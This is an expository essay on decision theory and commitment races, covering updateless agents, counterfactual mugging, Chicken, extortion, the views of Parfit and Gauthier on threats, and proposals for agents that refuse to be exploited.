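Suppose a narrow consequentialist hears about counterfactual mugging before the stranger tosses his coin. It can then turn itself into an agent that pays, which has an expected payoff of 450. In transparent Newcomb, a similar change would raise its average winnings by $979,010. If *s* is 0.3, the farmer saves an average of 3 per extortionist by becoming an agent that refuses. These are ordinary expected consequences of an action the agent can take now, so a narrow consequentialist that can predict its own later choices wants to make the change.

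An agent could make a separate commitment for each problem it foresees, or it could become updateless and cover them all. *The Commitment Races problem* compares going updateless to "making a bunch of commitments all at once". A driver who throws out her steering wheel fixes one action in one situation, whereas an agent that goes updateless fixes what it will do after every observation it might make. With just 20 possible observations and two actions for each, it has more than a million policies to choose from. It commits to whichever policy is best according to its current probabilities, probably before it has worked out which one that is.

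When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, a few years before he wrote the post, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He was later glad that he couldn't commit to anything. When a reader asked what would have gone wrong, he had no clear example, only a nervous feeling.

In the same exchange, Kokotajlo said that updateless agents are still cowards in his sense. If an agent's prior is that others have already committed to certain demands, the best policy under that prior is to give in to them. In the extortion example, this happens when *s* is above 0.6, because most extortionists will then carry out their threats whatever the farmer is like. She pays them for the same reason she pays for a landslide. Becoming updateless changes how she responds to people who look at her policy before deciding whether to threaten her.

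Updateless agents can also be bullies. A narrow consequentialist has to bind himself to make his threat credible, but if the man is updateless, he doesn't need to. If he expects more than one person in seven to pay, then threatening people and blocking the road if they refuse is a profitable policy by his prior, so he blocks it when somebody refuses. Anyone who can see that he reasons this way has good reason to believe the threat.

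### Predictions made before the change

An agent that changes itself may do so too late. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI system $150 million each, unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If he learns that the system reasons causally, he releases the virus. But if the system can rewrite itself before he gets hold of its code, it will make itself refuse to pay, and he will not release the virus.

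Now suppose he already has a copy of the system's original code and uses it to predict whether the system will rewrite itself before he decides. Since the copy reasons exactly as the system does, the system would do better to rewrite itself. But a causal agent assumes it can't influence what the copy does. If it expects the copy not to rewrite itself, it expects the researcher to release the virus, and it wants to remain able to pay him. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even spend $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses to pay.

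A causal agent that rewrites itself at noon will do well in problems that begin after noon, but will still do badly in those that began earlier. This gives it another reason to hurry, besides committing before its rivals do. The longer it waits, the more people may obtain a copy of the original agent, which pays.

The updateless rule alone doesn't solve this. An updateless causal agent still treats the researcher's copy as beyond its influence, so it pays. It would refuse only if it also reasoned that its choice determines what the copy does, as functional decision theory requires. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory formal account of this kind of dependence, and MacDermott and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a theory of it was still needed.

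### Resolute choice and binding

Philosophers had similar ideas before Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. McClennen questioned separability in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* and defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent makes a plan and carries it out, even if it later reaches a point where another action would serve it better from then on. A farmer who resolved last year never to pay extortionists refuses today, although she would save 4 by paying. A sophisticated farmer would have predicted that she would give in, and wouldn't have made the plan unless she could bind herself to it.

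Resolute choice seems to require an actual plan, and in counterfactual mugging you have had no chance to make one. The online essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that McClennen's approach may fail in unforeseen situations for this reason, though its author admits to not having read the philosophical works in full. The objection depends on how general a plan can be, since one as broad as "do whatever I would have planned to do" covers unforeseen situations too. But an agent with that plan is hardly different from an updateless one.

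The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached almost the same rule in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Under his "cohesive" decision theory, you do what you would have bound yourself to do, even if you never had the chance. You reconstruct the beliefs you began with, find the plan they give the highest expected payoff, and take the action that plan assigns to your present situation. Soares and Fallenstein describe his proposal as similar to Dai's, and credit David Gauthier with arguing in 1994 for choosing between whole policies.

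### A theory of commitment or of choice

People who agree that the farmer should become someone who refuses can still disagree about whether refusing is rational once the man is at her gate. Parfit thought it could be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In one of his stories, you are the slave of a man who has a bomb and carries out every threat he makes. You free yourself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and he can see that you have changed. One day he forgets this and threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. You ignore him, and he sets off the bomb. Parfit held that you were right to change yourself, but that ignoring this threat was irrational because you knew it would be disastrous for you.

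The philosopher William MacAskill devised a more extreme case to criticise functional decision theory. In the version given in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, you must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a visible bomb, and you will burn to death if you take it. The right box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because he predicted you would see it and take the right box. He would have left the box empty if he had predicted you would take the left one.

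Functional decision theory recommends the left box. Evaluated before the prediction is made, a policy of taking the left box has a one in a trillion trillion chance of leading to burning to death, while a policy of taking the right box almost certainly leads to hours of cleaning. An updateless agent therefore takes the left box unless it considers burning to death more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has called this recommendation "insane".

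The essay suggests that theories like this are really about commitment. Decision theory would then tell us which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would tell us when to make our future selves choose irrationally. Someone who takes the left box is honouring a good bet that their earlier self made and, through extraordinarily bad luck, lost. This view recommends the same behaviour without requiring anyone to call burning to death the rational choice. The essay treats the view as useful but doesn't fully accept it, because explaining why the behaviour is right eventually raises metaphysical questions that the view was meant to avoid.

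For commitment races, the important difference between the two views is when the agent becomes updateless. If updatelessness is the correct way to choose, an agent might be built to choose that way from the start. If it is a commitment, the agent has to make it at some point, and anyone who predicted the agent before then may still exploit it. The essay argues that the distinction hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them precisely enough. AI systems are more exposed because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, others can copy or inspect their code and model weights.

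## Whether updateless agents avoid the race

An updateless driver whose policy is to go straight doesn't need to throw out her steering wheel, since anyone who can read her code knows she will keep to it. She is hard to pressure into swerving, but she can still crash into another updateless driver with the same policy.

In the earlier model, each driver either commits before looking, or waits, looks, and swerves if the other has committed. Waiting is better only if the chance that the other has committed is above 2/13, or about 15 per cent. Suppose two updateless drivers each have a prior that puts this chance at 10 per cent. Each then expects 3.5 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both commit and both get −10. This happens even if they see each other's commitments in time to swerve, because an updateless driver keeps to her policy. A narrow consequentialist who still had her steering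 wheel would swerve.

If a driver's prior says 20 per cent, waiting is worth 2.6 and committing is worth 2, so she waits. The results for two drivers are then:

| | Second driver's prior says 10% | Second driver's prior says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver's prior says 10%** | −10, −10 | 5, 1 |
| **First driver's prior says 20%** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The payoffs are again those of Chicken, but nobody chooses a row or a column, so the result depends on the drivers' initial priors. The two who crash both have the figure 10 per cent in their priors, but they don't really agree, because each expects the other to give way. If each driver's prior matched what such drivers actually do, they would be back in the earlier equilibrium, where crashes are rare.

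### Deciding what to respond to

Martín Soto, a researcher who had worked on updatelessness with Demski, made the general argument in 2024. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well to what it learns, but others who foresee its response can steer it. A driver who swerves whenever the other driver has committed to going straight never crashes, but she gives him a motive to commit. If she goes straight whatever he does, she removes that motive, but she crashes if he has committed anyway. Which policy is better depends on what he is like. An updateless agent has to choose a policy from its prior, before it has the information it would need to judge whether the choice was wise.

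Soto argued that letting an agent learn everything first and then choose which information to use only moves the problem to that choice. If the choice depends on everything the agent has learned, others can steer the agent through it, and if it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent is updateless.

Yudkowsky objected that agents that are afraid to learn didn't match his understanding of updatelessness. On his account, an updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. The updateless driver can safely look at the other car because she will still follow her policy whatever she sees. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a perverse agent that punished her for looking even though it lost by doing so.

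Soto agreed with this, and admitted that he had perhaps unfairly caricatured updateless agents to make his point. He meant that the hard part is deciding beforehand which information to respond to. The drivers in the example above crash because each decided beforehand, from a poor prior, to ignore whatever she saw, not because they looked. So Yudkowsky is right about information, but his reply doesn't explain how an updateless agent could know that its prior is good enough to fix a policy.

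Soto also considered the view, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, that superintelligences will surely be clever enough to coordinate. Greater intelligence makes a fixed task easier, such as beating a human at Go, but it doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself, which improves as you do. Soto thought bargaining was more like playing the copy, because cleverer agents find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to get a little more than their share. The gains in cooperation might outgrow the gains in exploitation, but that needs an argument. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or would reach efficient bargains without falling into commitment races.

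One reader doubted that updateless agents could race, because an updateless agent's decision follows from its program and its prior. While it calculates, it is only discovering what it was always going to do, so neither agent decides first. Soto accepted that each program's output is already fixed, but neither agent knows that output while it is still reasoning. If an agent thinks its choice makes some response from the other more likely, perhaps because the other is roughly simulating it, it has a reason to choose with that response in mind. It may even decide against simulating the other, in case the other notices and becomes more aggressive. An agent has no reason to race if it thinks the other's choice is unrelated to its own.

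Agents that commit in this way may not last long. Soto compared them to gamblers who maximise their expected winnings and go broke sooner than those who stake only part of their money. A driver who commits from her prior gets 5 or −10, while a driver who always responds gets at least 1. But drivers who always respond may lose most of what they have to those who exploit them, and Soto didn't know which effect would be stronger.

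### Acting as though one moved first

Philosophers had noticed a similar danger much earlier. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) commented on a paper by McClennen that discussed a rule for rating strategies. The rule rates each strategy by how well you would do if your opponent had correctly foreseen it and chosen his best response. In Chicken, going straight rates 5, because the best response is to swerve, and swerving rates 1, because the best response is to go straight. Two drivers who follow the rule therefore both go straight and crash. Gibbard and McClennen agreed that the rule was bad, since it makes each driver act as though she moved first when she doesn't.

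An updateless driver reasons in almost the same way if she believes the other driver can predict her policy. If he does predict it and best-responds, she does well. But if both drivers reason this way, each expects the other to adapt, and at least one of them must be wrong.

McClennen blamed standard game theory's assumption that rational players foresee each other's conclusions. Gibbard thought the assumption was harmless as long as nobody confused two statements. A driver may reasonably believe "if I am going to go straight, he expects me to", because she trusts him to work out what is rational for her. But it doesn't follow that if she *were* to go straight, he would have expected it.

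Gibbard illustrated the difference with an arithmetic problem. Suppose you have won two prizes, of $58 and $67, but will receive them only if you mark the correct total on a multiple-choice test. You know that you are good at arithmetic, so if you conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But it would be foolish to mark $130 just because you would rather have $130 than $125. Your skill makes your answer good evidence of what the total is, but your answer doesn't affect the total.

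Someone who favours updatelessness could answer that the driver's choice is more than a sign if the other driver is running her code, since whatever she decides, his copy decides too. That may be true, but she then needs to know that he has finished running the code in time to respond. Gibbard's example of ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana, shows why she can't take this for granted. Both players jump and land on one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid this. Two deterministic robots playing ampeh couldn't both predict each other in time, even if each could see the other's program, because one would then always match and the other would always avoid a match. At least one of them must fail to predict the other, even though it has all the information it needs.

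### How long to think before fixing a policy

Real agents also face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what they know but that they haven't computed. Soto adapts counterfactual mugging by replacing the coin toss with the trillionth digit of pi, so that the stranger asks for money if, say, the digit is even. An agent that hasn't computed the digit can treat it like a fair coin, and may prefer to be an agent that pays. If it computes the digit and lets its actions depend on the result, it loses the advantage of being such an agent. So it has a reason not to compute the digit, even though the digit may be useful for other things.

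If the agent knew exactly what those other things were, it could have both. For example, it could resolve to compute the digit only if a quiz show host asked for it, and to forget it right afterwards. But the agent usually doesn't know what it will need, or even which facts it might come across.

An updateless agent has to decide how long to think before fixing a policy. A contributor to *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* described this as a choice between thinking longer to decide better and thinking less to have more control over agents that reason about you. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for instance, an agent might decide early on to take only one box if it ever finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take both. The contributor speculated that this would make the predictor less likely to find such a proof. An agent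 that had already found the proof could no longer adopt the policy for that reason.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes fixing the policy after the agent's beliefs have become fairly sensible but before the critical information arrives. It acknowledges that this is "just a dirty trick" and would depend on choosing the right moment. In Chicken, the driver would think long enough to understand the payoffs, then stop before working out what the other driver will do. But a sensible prior includes knowledge of how such drivers usually behave, which is most of what she needs to predict the other driver.

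Wei Dai tried to treat how long to think as part of the decision. In one of his examples, a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates you for 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation. It predicts that you will take one box if the simulated you has chosen one box by then, and not otherwise. You have 10²⁰⁰ free steps in which to decide. If you use them all, the simulation ends before it reaches your answer. The predictor then doesn't predict one box, so you lose even if you eventually choose it.

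Dai's proposal, UDT2, dates from January 2011, and he later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two updateless programs, A and B, where B has vastly more time to think than A. While working out the consequences of its options, B is likely to simulate A and learn what A does. B then treats A's choice as settled and defects. Dai thought A should protect itself by turning into a new program, K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within a time limit. If A does this and B doesn't, A defects, and B gets at most 1 with the payoffs given earlier. If B also turns into K, both cooperate and each gets 2. So B does best by turning into K too, even if it has already foreseen what A will do.

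An agent using UDT2 chooses which program to become and how long to compute before becoming it. Dai suggested interrupting the agent's reasoning at intervals and comparing all the programs it could become then, including one that continues reasoning and repeats the comparison later. He didn't have a precise formulation, and when he reposted the idea he wrote that he wasn't very happy with it.

UDT2 shows how an agent with little time can compete with one that has far more, but it is less clear that UDT2 would ease a commitment race. K works well in the prisoner's dilemma because both programs gain from the same agreement. In Chicken, a driver could turn into a program that tosses a coin if the other driver becomes the same program, and otherwise goes straight. But she could just as easily choose a program under which she always goes straight and he always swerves. Each driver would then want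 to write the program that the other has to copy.

Kokotajlo has suggested a more cautious first commitment. The agent resolves to keep thinking, but not to think in any detail about what hostile agents might do until it understands commitment races better and has adopted a good way of bargaining. He thought things might mostly work out if agents were wise enough to make this commitment before they had learned much about one another.

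This would let an agent learn most of mathematics and science without exposing itself, so it could lose much less by waiting. But it is hard to know which thoughts to avoid. Soto pointed out that you can learn something about what the other player will do even by thinking about the basic incentives in a game. The driver can't work out whether committing is worthwhile without some estimate of *q*, the probability that the other driver has committed. Her caution also doesn't stop a rival from committing at once without thinking about her.

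### Changing what the agent updates on

A reader of Soto's argument proposed that agents should update on the results of their own computations but not on their observations. Such agents would still pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging, where they observe the coin, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. They would refuse to pay in the version that uses a digit of pi, but the reader was willing to accept that loss because such cases seemed rare.

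Soto first objected that no sharp line divides what an agent computes from what it observes, though he was prepared to set this aside. His more serious objection was that other agents may not give up the advantage of ignoring what they compute. If a driver of the proposed kind works out that the other driver will go straight whatever she does, she still swerves, just as a narrow consequentialist would. The proposal therefore removes the race only if nearly everybody follows it. She could bind herself beforehand to ignore such results, but she would have to do that before she had thought much, which is the original problem. Kokotajlo found it plausible that updatelessness about observations alone would ease the problem somewhat, though he wished he could explain exactly why.

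Another proposal has agents reason from a prior so early that they don't yet know who they are or what they value, then keep the commitments they would have made from that position. Behind this veil of ignorance, a person who might turn out to be either driver would choose the coin toss, which has an average payoff of 3, over a race, which averages 2.69.

One critic answered that there may be several natural veils. If there are five, and one is slightly better for a particular agent, that agent has a reason to commit early to accepting only that one, and the race begins again over which veil to use. Choosing behind a veil can also favor aggression if some agents care enormously about winning. Suppose going straight while the other swerves is worth 50 to the second driver instead of 5. Someone who might be either driver then expects 14.25 from the coin toss and 25.5 from a rule that the first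 driver always swerves. The proposer thought this would be the best outcome. The critic didn't want to hand everything over to an agent whose utility grew exponentially with the number of paperclips. It is also hard to see why the first driver would agree to the rule once she knew which driver she was.

### Open-minded updatelessness

The drivers at the start of this section had each considered that the other might have committed, but an agent in a hurry may not think of a possibility at all, like someone who plays a board game without knowing one of its rules. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of such a possibility.

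A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and carries on with its plan. An open-minded agent replaces its prior with the one it should have held at the beginning if it had thought of everything it can think of now. It then follows the policy that looks best under the new prior, out of those that fit what it has already done. Unlike an agent that updates in the ordinary way, it takes the new possibility into account without treating what it has seen as evidence for that possibility.

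In the example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first but foresees her policy perfectly. With the payoffs Macé and colleagues use, Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. At first she thinks that all predictors best-respond to the policy they foresee, which would put her first in logical time, so her best policy seems to be to go straight whatever he does. Then he goes straight too, and she realizes he may be "crazy", meaning that he goes straight no matter what he foresees.

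Let *p* be the probability she thinks she should have given to crazy predictors from the start. A policy of going straight regardless is worth −10*p*, because she crashes only with the crazy ones. A policy of swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1, because normal predictors foresee it and go straight too. So the open-minded Alice swerves if *p* is above one in ten and otherwise goes straight. If *p* is one in five, the comparison is:

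| Alice's policy when he goes straight | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| **Swerve** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The closed-minded Alice goes straight in every case, and the updateful Alice always swerves.

The table also shows how others can exploit an open-minded agent. A normal predictor who knows that Alice is open-minded can go straight just to make her think of crazy predictors, and she then swerves. Macé and colleagues considered an agent that revises its policy except where doing so would let others exploit it in this way. If Alice were such an agent, she would go straight and average −2 instead of −1. They preferred the exploitable version, reasoning that Alice would have chosen to swerve if she had been fully aware from the start.

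Kokotajlo objected that this proposal doesn't end the race. Agents can influence what others become aware of by acting in ways the others hadn't imagined, so they would hurry to commit to strange threats, hoping their victims would revise their priors and give in. A defender of the proposal answered that others gain only by making you aware of things you would have wanted to know at the outset. That is a fair defence of Alice's choice, but it doesn't answer the point that the predictor still profits from frightening her.

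Open-mindedness also doesn't help the two drivers who crashed at the start of this section. Each had already given a 10 per cent probability to the other having committed. Seeing the other's commitment doesn't make either driver aware of a possibility they hadn't considered, so both still go straight. The rule protects agents against possibilities they haven't thought of, which matters a good deal if they commit early, but not against those they considered and thought unlikely.

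An open-minded agent also might not stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues note that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent under pressure may therefore want to become closed-minded.

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, went further, arguing that an updateless agent should sometimes revise its prior even when no new possibility has occurred to it. He imagines a stranger who plays counterfactual mugging with you every week, always using the same coin toss. You pay $100 a week forever, because you would have received $10,000 a week if the coin had landed the other way. An updateless agent that pays once will keep paying. Demski expects many readers to feel after a hundred weeks that they are wasting money on a world that doesn't exist, and to feel this more strongly if the stranger uses a digit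 of pi.

In his other example, Lizard World, your prior gives you an even chance of being born among lizards who greatly reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully on Earth. An updateless agent with this prior refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth, even after learning that it was born there, because that policy earns the reward in Lizard World. Although nobody would deliberately choose such a prior, an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds, any of which may interfere with what the agent does in this one.

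*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* discusses agents whose prior lags behind what they know. Such an agent acts as though it were updateless, but uses the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward without limit. It can pay a stranger who tosses a new coin every week, but it eventually stops paying one who keeps using the same old toss, because it comes to accept how that coin landed. Demski uses this example to show what is wrong with never learning, and doesn't firmly endorse it as a rule.

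Demski also raises the obvious objection. An agent that expects to revise its prior expects to act later against what looks best to it now, so it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that never revises. Demski replies that this assumes the agent trusts its prior. Suppose programmers had to give an AI system the prior that best represents humanity's, and had two candidates but couldn't tell which was right. They would want the system to find out rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two. Demski argues that people are in the same position because they are still working out which prior they ought to use. One of the people behind the 2023 proposal commented on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that they had always meant the prior to be open to revision through "philosophy", which included reflection on how to set priors.

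This might rescue the two drivers. Each could realise that 10 per cent was too low, since a driver who reasons as she does will also commit, and then raise her estimate and swerve. But if one driver expects the other to reconsider, she has a good reason not to. Anyone who can persist for long enough can also exploit an agent who revises her prior in response to experience. If a man blocks the farmer's road every week however often she refuses to pay, she will eventually conclude that he does so whatever her policy is, and start to pay. Soto concluded that open-mindedness doesn't remove the trade-off he had described, though it may help agents find partial commitments that are fairly safe.

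### A solution withdrawn within days

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (12 April 2025) claimed that agents don't really need to hurry to commit. An agent has to commit before it simulates the others and learns their commitments, and before it has used so much computing power that they can no longer simulate it. Within those limits it can take as long as it likes, so a superintelligence has time to choose a sensible commitment.

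If everyone commits before looking, their commitments may still conflict, so the post includes a scheme for limiting the damage. For example, two agents dividing a pie each commit to taking 51 per cent. Each also commits to destroying anything the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. They start with half each, and after the destruction each has 47 per cent. The extra punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting a timid partner, and lose nothing if it met a firm one.

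The scheme works well when the demands overlap only slightly. On the same terms, if each agent demands 50 + *e* per cent, each ends up with 50 − 3*e* per cent. Two agents that each demand 60 per cent keep 20 per cent each, and if both demand two thirds, they destroy the whole pie. The scheme therefore relies on the agents having similar ideas of a fair share before they look. The author expected superintelligences to guess each other's demands well.

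The next day the author began to doubt the argument, which required each side to think about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be influenced by it, and put the chance that the solution worked at 75 per cent. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent refuses all threats, except that it yields to an opponent that has turned itself into "a rock with an ultimatum" without realising that the agent would make this exception. The exception spares the agent some ruinous fights, and it doesn't seem to encourage more opponents to turn themselves into rocks, because it excludes everyone it might have influenced.

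The updateless farmer could have used a similar exception, but she couldn't tell which men would have threatened her anyway. An agent that can simulate a rival's past reasoning might be able to tell. But if enough agents make the exception, others benefit from becoming rocks after all, at least if they do it without knowing why it benefits them. This rewards agents that commit before thinking about their opponents, so the original race may return. The author kept only the more modest claim that the scheme could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

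A reader defended the conclusion with a different argument. Refusing a rock punishes whoever decided to become one, and if agents often hide behind rocks, others will learn to refuse all rocks, even those that look innocent. The author thought this might be a better explanation than the one in the post. It works only if refusing can influence agents that may be too simple to simulate the agent that refuses. The author at first thought that was impossible, then suggested that even a complex mind may decide by simpler rules, some of which a simple agent could imagine.

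## Agents that refuse to be exploited

The updateless farmer pays an extortionist if she thinks most extortionists would have threatened her anyway. A farmer who refuses on principle doesn't make that calculation, so an extortionist gains nothing by convincing her that he was always going to block her road. He also has no reason to hurry, since committing early gets no more out of her than committing late. But refusing can be ruinous if he has already committed, and philosophers were arguing about whether refusing is rational long before anyone wrote about commitment races.

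### Parfit's threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings. Suppose a man says that he will do something unless his neighbour does as he asks. This is a warning if carrying it out would be worse only for the neighbour, and a threat if it would be worse for both of them.

Parfit imagines people who are transparent (they can't deceive one another) and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and telling everyone about it. He could then insist on the largest share of whatever they produce together, because the others would lose by refusing him. He could even make them his slaves by threatening to destroy everybody, himself included. He gains the advantage of committing first by changing his character, as a driver in a game of Chicken does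 by removing his steering wheel.

Parfit's answer was to become a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats even when she knows that this will be worse for her. A threat-fulfiller can see that she would ignore his threat and that he would then have to carry it out, harming himself, so he doesn't threaten her. Parfit thought transparent people would probably do best as threat-ignorers who also keep their promises, since others would be willing to make agreements with them.

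As in any commitment race, though, this remedy depends on who commits first. In the story of the bomb and the coconut, the slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. Parfit remarks that the master had foolishly not threatened to ignore such a change. If the master had announced at the start that he would go on making and fulfilling the same threats whatever his slave became, the slave would have expected to die for changing. A slave who cared only about his own interests would then have stayed as he was.

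Parfit called the slave who dies over the coconut "rationally irrational". It was rational for him to make himself believe that ignoring threats is rational, but the belief is false, and the benefits of holding it don't make it true.

### Gauthier's reply

Gauthier thought that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have. He at first accepted that the slave should therefore keep the coconut and die.

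Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) examines how Gauthier later weakened his view. Gauthier came to say that you should act on a disposition only while you have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. This revised view still tells you to die over a coconut if the disposition has done you more good than harm overall. Suppose it saved your life some years ago, when you would otherwise have obeyed a fatal order, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. You would then have to die minutes before you would have been freed. If Gauthier instead required the disposition to be benefiting you now, he would lose his defence of keeping promises, because being trustworthy benefits you when you make an agreement but often only disadvantages you when you have to keep it.

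Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives a more careful test of when it is rational to keep a commitment. Two farmers would both gain from helping each other harvest. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to move to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. Gauthier argues that it is rational for him to help anyway, because trading help leaves him better off than if he had never given his word. If he reasoned otherwise, he couldn't sincerely promise to help, and his neighbour would leave him to harvest alone.

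A failed threat doesn't pass this test, since someone who carries it out ends up worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier recognised that this undercut his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. A general policy of making threats can still pass, because the gains from threats that worked may outweigh the loss from carrying out one that failed. The exception is an "apocalyptic" threat, where the loss from carrying it out would be greater than anything the whole policy could gain. Gauthier added briefly that the rational response to people who make threats may be a policy of "threat resistance".

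Gauthier didn't develop that policy, but his test can be applied to the farmer with the road. Resisting leaves her 4 worse off than paying when a man blocks the road anyway, and 6 better off when it deters him. The policy therefore benefits her if it deters more than two men for every three it fails to deter. The updateless farmer refuses under the same condition, when fewer than 60 per cent of extortionists threaten everybody. But she relies on her prior, whereas Gauthier's farmer relies on what she now believes about how the policy has turned out. If a man threatens something so terrible that resisting him once would do her more harm than the policy could ever prevent, Gauthier's test seems to let her pay, which gives extortionists who know this a reason to make such threats.

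Parfit and Gauthier agree that she should become someone who resists, so their dispute affects her behaviour only if she finds it hard to do what she considers irrational. Gauthier thought that people who believed retaliation was irrational couldn't sincerely intend to retaliate. Parfit answered that they might manage it indirectly. In one of his cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threatening him is now pointless. A software agent might achieve the same effect by editing its own code.

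### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair demands

Refusing every unfair demand outright is a blunt policy, and Yudkowsky has proposed a gentler one. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on a division, and otherwise get nothing. He regards $5 each as fair. If the other person insists on $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. In general, he accepts a demand of *d* dollars, where *d* is more than 5, with a probability slightly below 5/*d*. The demander then averages slightly less than *d* × 5/*d*, or $5, however much he asks for. Ignoring the "slightly", the results are:

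| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Refuser's average | What accepting would give the refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 3 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |

The date of the demander's commitment doesn't appear in the formula, so he can't do better by committing earlier. Yudkowsky concluded that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems to be committed.

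The rule also works fairly well when people honestly disagree about what is fair. If one person sincerely believes that $6 is his fair share, the two still reach a deal five times in six and waste an average of $1.67. In Kokotajlo's story, the two AI systems go to war over a similar difference between their bargaining solutions.

This mildness makes the rule a weak deterrent when not everybody follows it. Suppose some people accept any demand and the rest follow the rule, which holds a greedy demander to an average of $4.90. A demand of $9 gets $9 from those who yield and $4.90 from the others, while a demand of $5 gets $5 from everybody. The greedy demand is better unless about 98 per cent of people follow the rule. If the rule's followers instead turned down every unfair demand, they would deter a demand of $9 once they made up about 44 per cent of the population. But each refusal would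 cost them $1, more than twice what the rule costs them, and every honest disagreement would leave both sides with nothing.

Kokotajlo calls the rule nonconsequentialist because of the last two columns of the table. Once someone has demanded $6 and the demand can't be changed, accepting it is worth $4 and following the rule is worth $3.33, so a narrow consequentialist accepts. Someone who follows the rule would presumably take the $4 if a faulty cash machine offered $4 or nothing, because there would be nobody to discourage, just as someone who refuses extortionists still pays to clear a landslide.

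So Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo may both be right when the first says that sensible agents don't race and the second says that narrow consequentialists do. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle these cases gracefully, but he was less sure that the AI systems people build will be like that.

### A classifier for exploitation

Kokotajlo has sketched how one might make an otherwise ordinary expected utility maximiser refuse to be exploited. Whenever the agent decides what to do, it uses a classifier that rates how far an imagined situation would count as the agent being exploited. In one version, the classifier works as a constraint, and the agent never takes an action whose exploitation rating is too high. In the other, being exploited has a huge negative utility, which the agent weighs against everything else. Kokotajlo suspected that the two versions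 might be equivalent.

They can differ in the farmer's case. The penalty is a much larger version of *k*, her dislike of giving in to extortionists. If it is 1,000, a man who threatens damage worth 5,000 can still get almost 4,000 from her. The penalty can also make her turn away honest people. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the road crew started the landslide themselves, paying them 6 carries an expected penalty of 10, for a total loss of 16, so she would rather leave the road blocked and lose 10.

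Suppose instead that she is constrained never to pay anyone who is more likely than not to be exploiting her. She pays the crew and refuses the man, however much damage he threatens. But she pays him his 6 if he disguises his roadblock well enough that she thinks it is probably a landslide.

Kokotajlo was mostly concerned about the classifier's mistakes. An adversary might find an exploitative scheme that the classifier misses, or the classifier might be so inaccurate that the agent loses many good deals. He thought the problem might not be hard, though an adversary that is far more intelligent than the agent, or that can simulate it in detail and search for a scheme the classifier misses, will probably exploit the agent anyway. The classifier could count anything found by such a search as exploitation, which would leave the agent vulnerable only to searches it didn't know about. He also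 imagined an agent that revises its classifier through moral reasoning but applies the classifier to that reasoning too, so that it doesn't reason its way into abandoning its defences.

### How refusers change the race

Agents like these also affect how much others gain by committing. In Chicken, suppose a share *n* of drivers never swerve for someone who has thrown out her steering wheel, but will toss a coin when both drivers still have their wheels. By the earlier calculation, throwing out the wheel is then worthwhile only when *n* is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent.

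Kokotajlo made the same point without numbers. An agent has a very strong incentive to bully if it is confident that the others are narrow consequentialists. If it expects many of them to have defences, it has an incentive not to bully, because bullies will waste resources and get into nasty fights, and the others may even gang up on them in advance.

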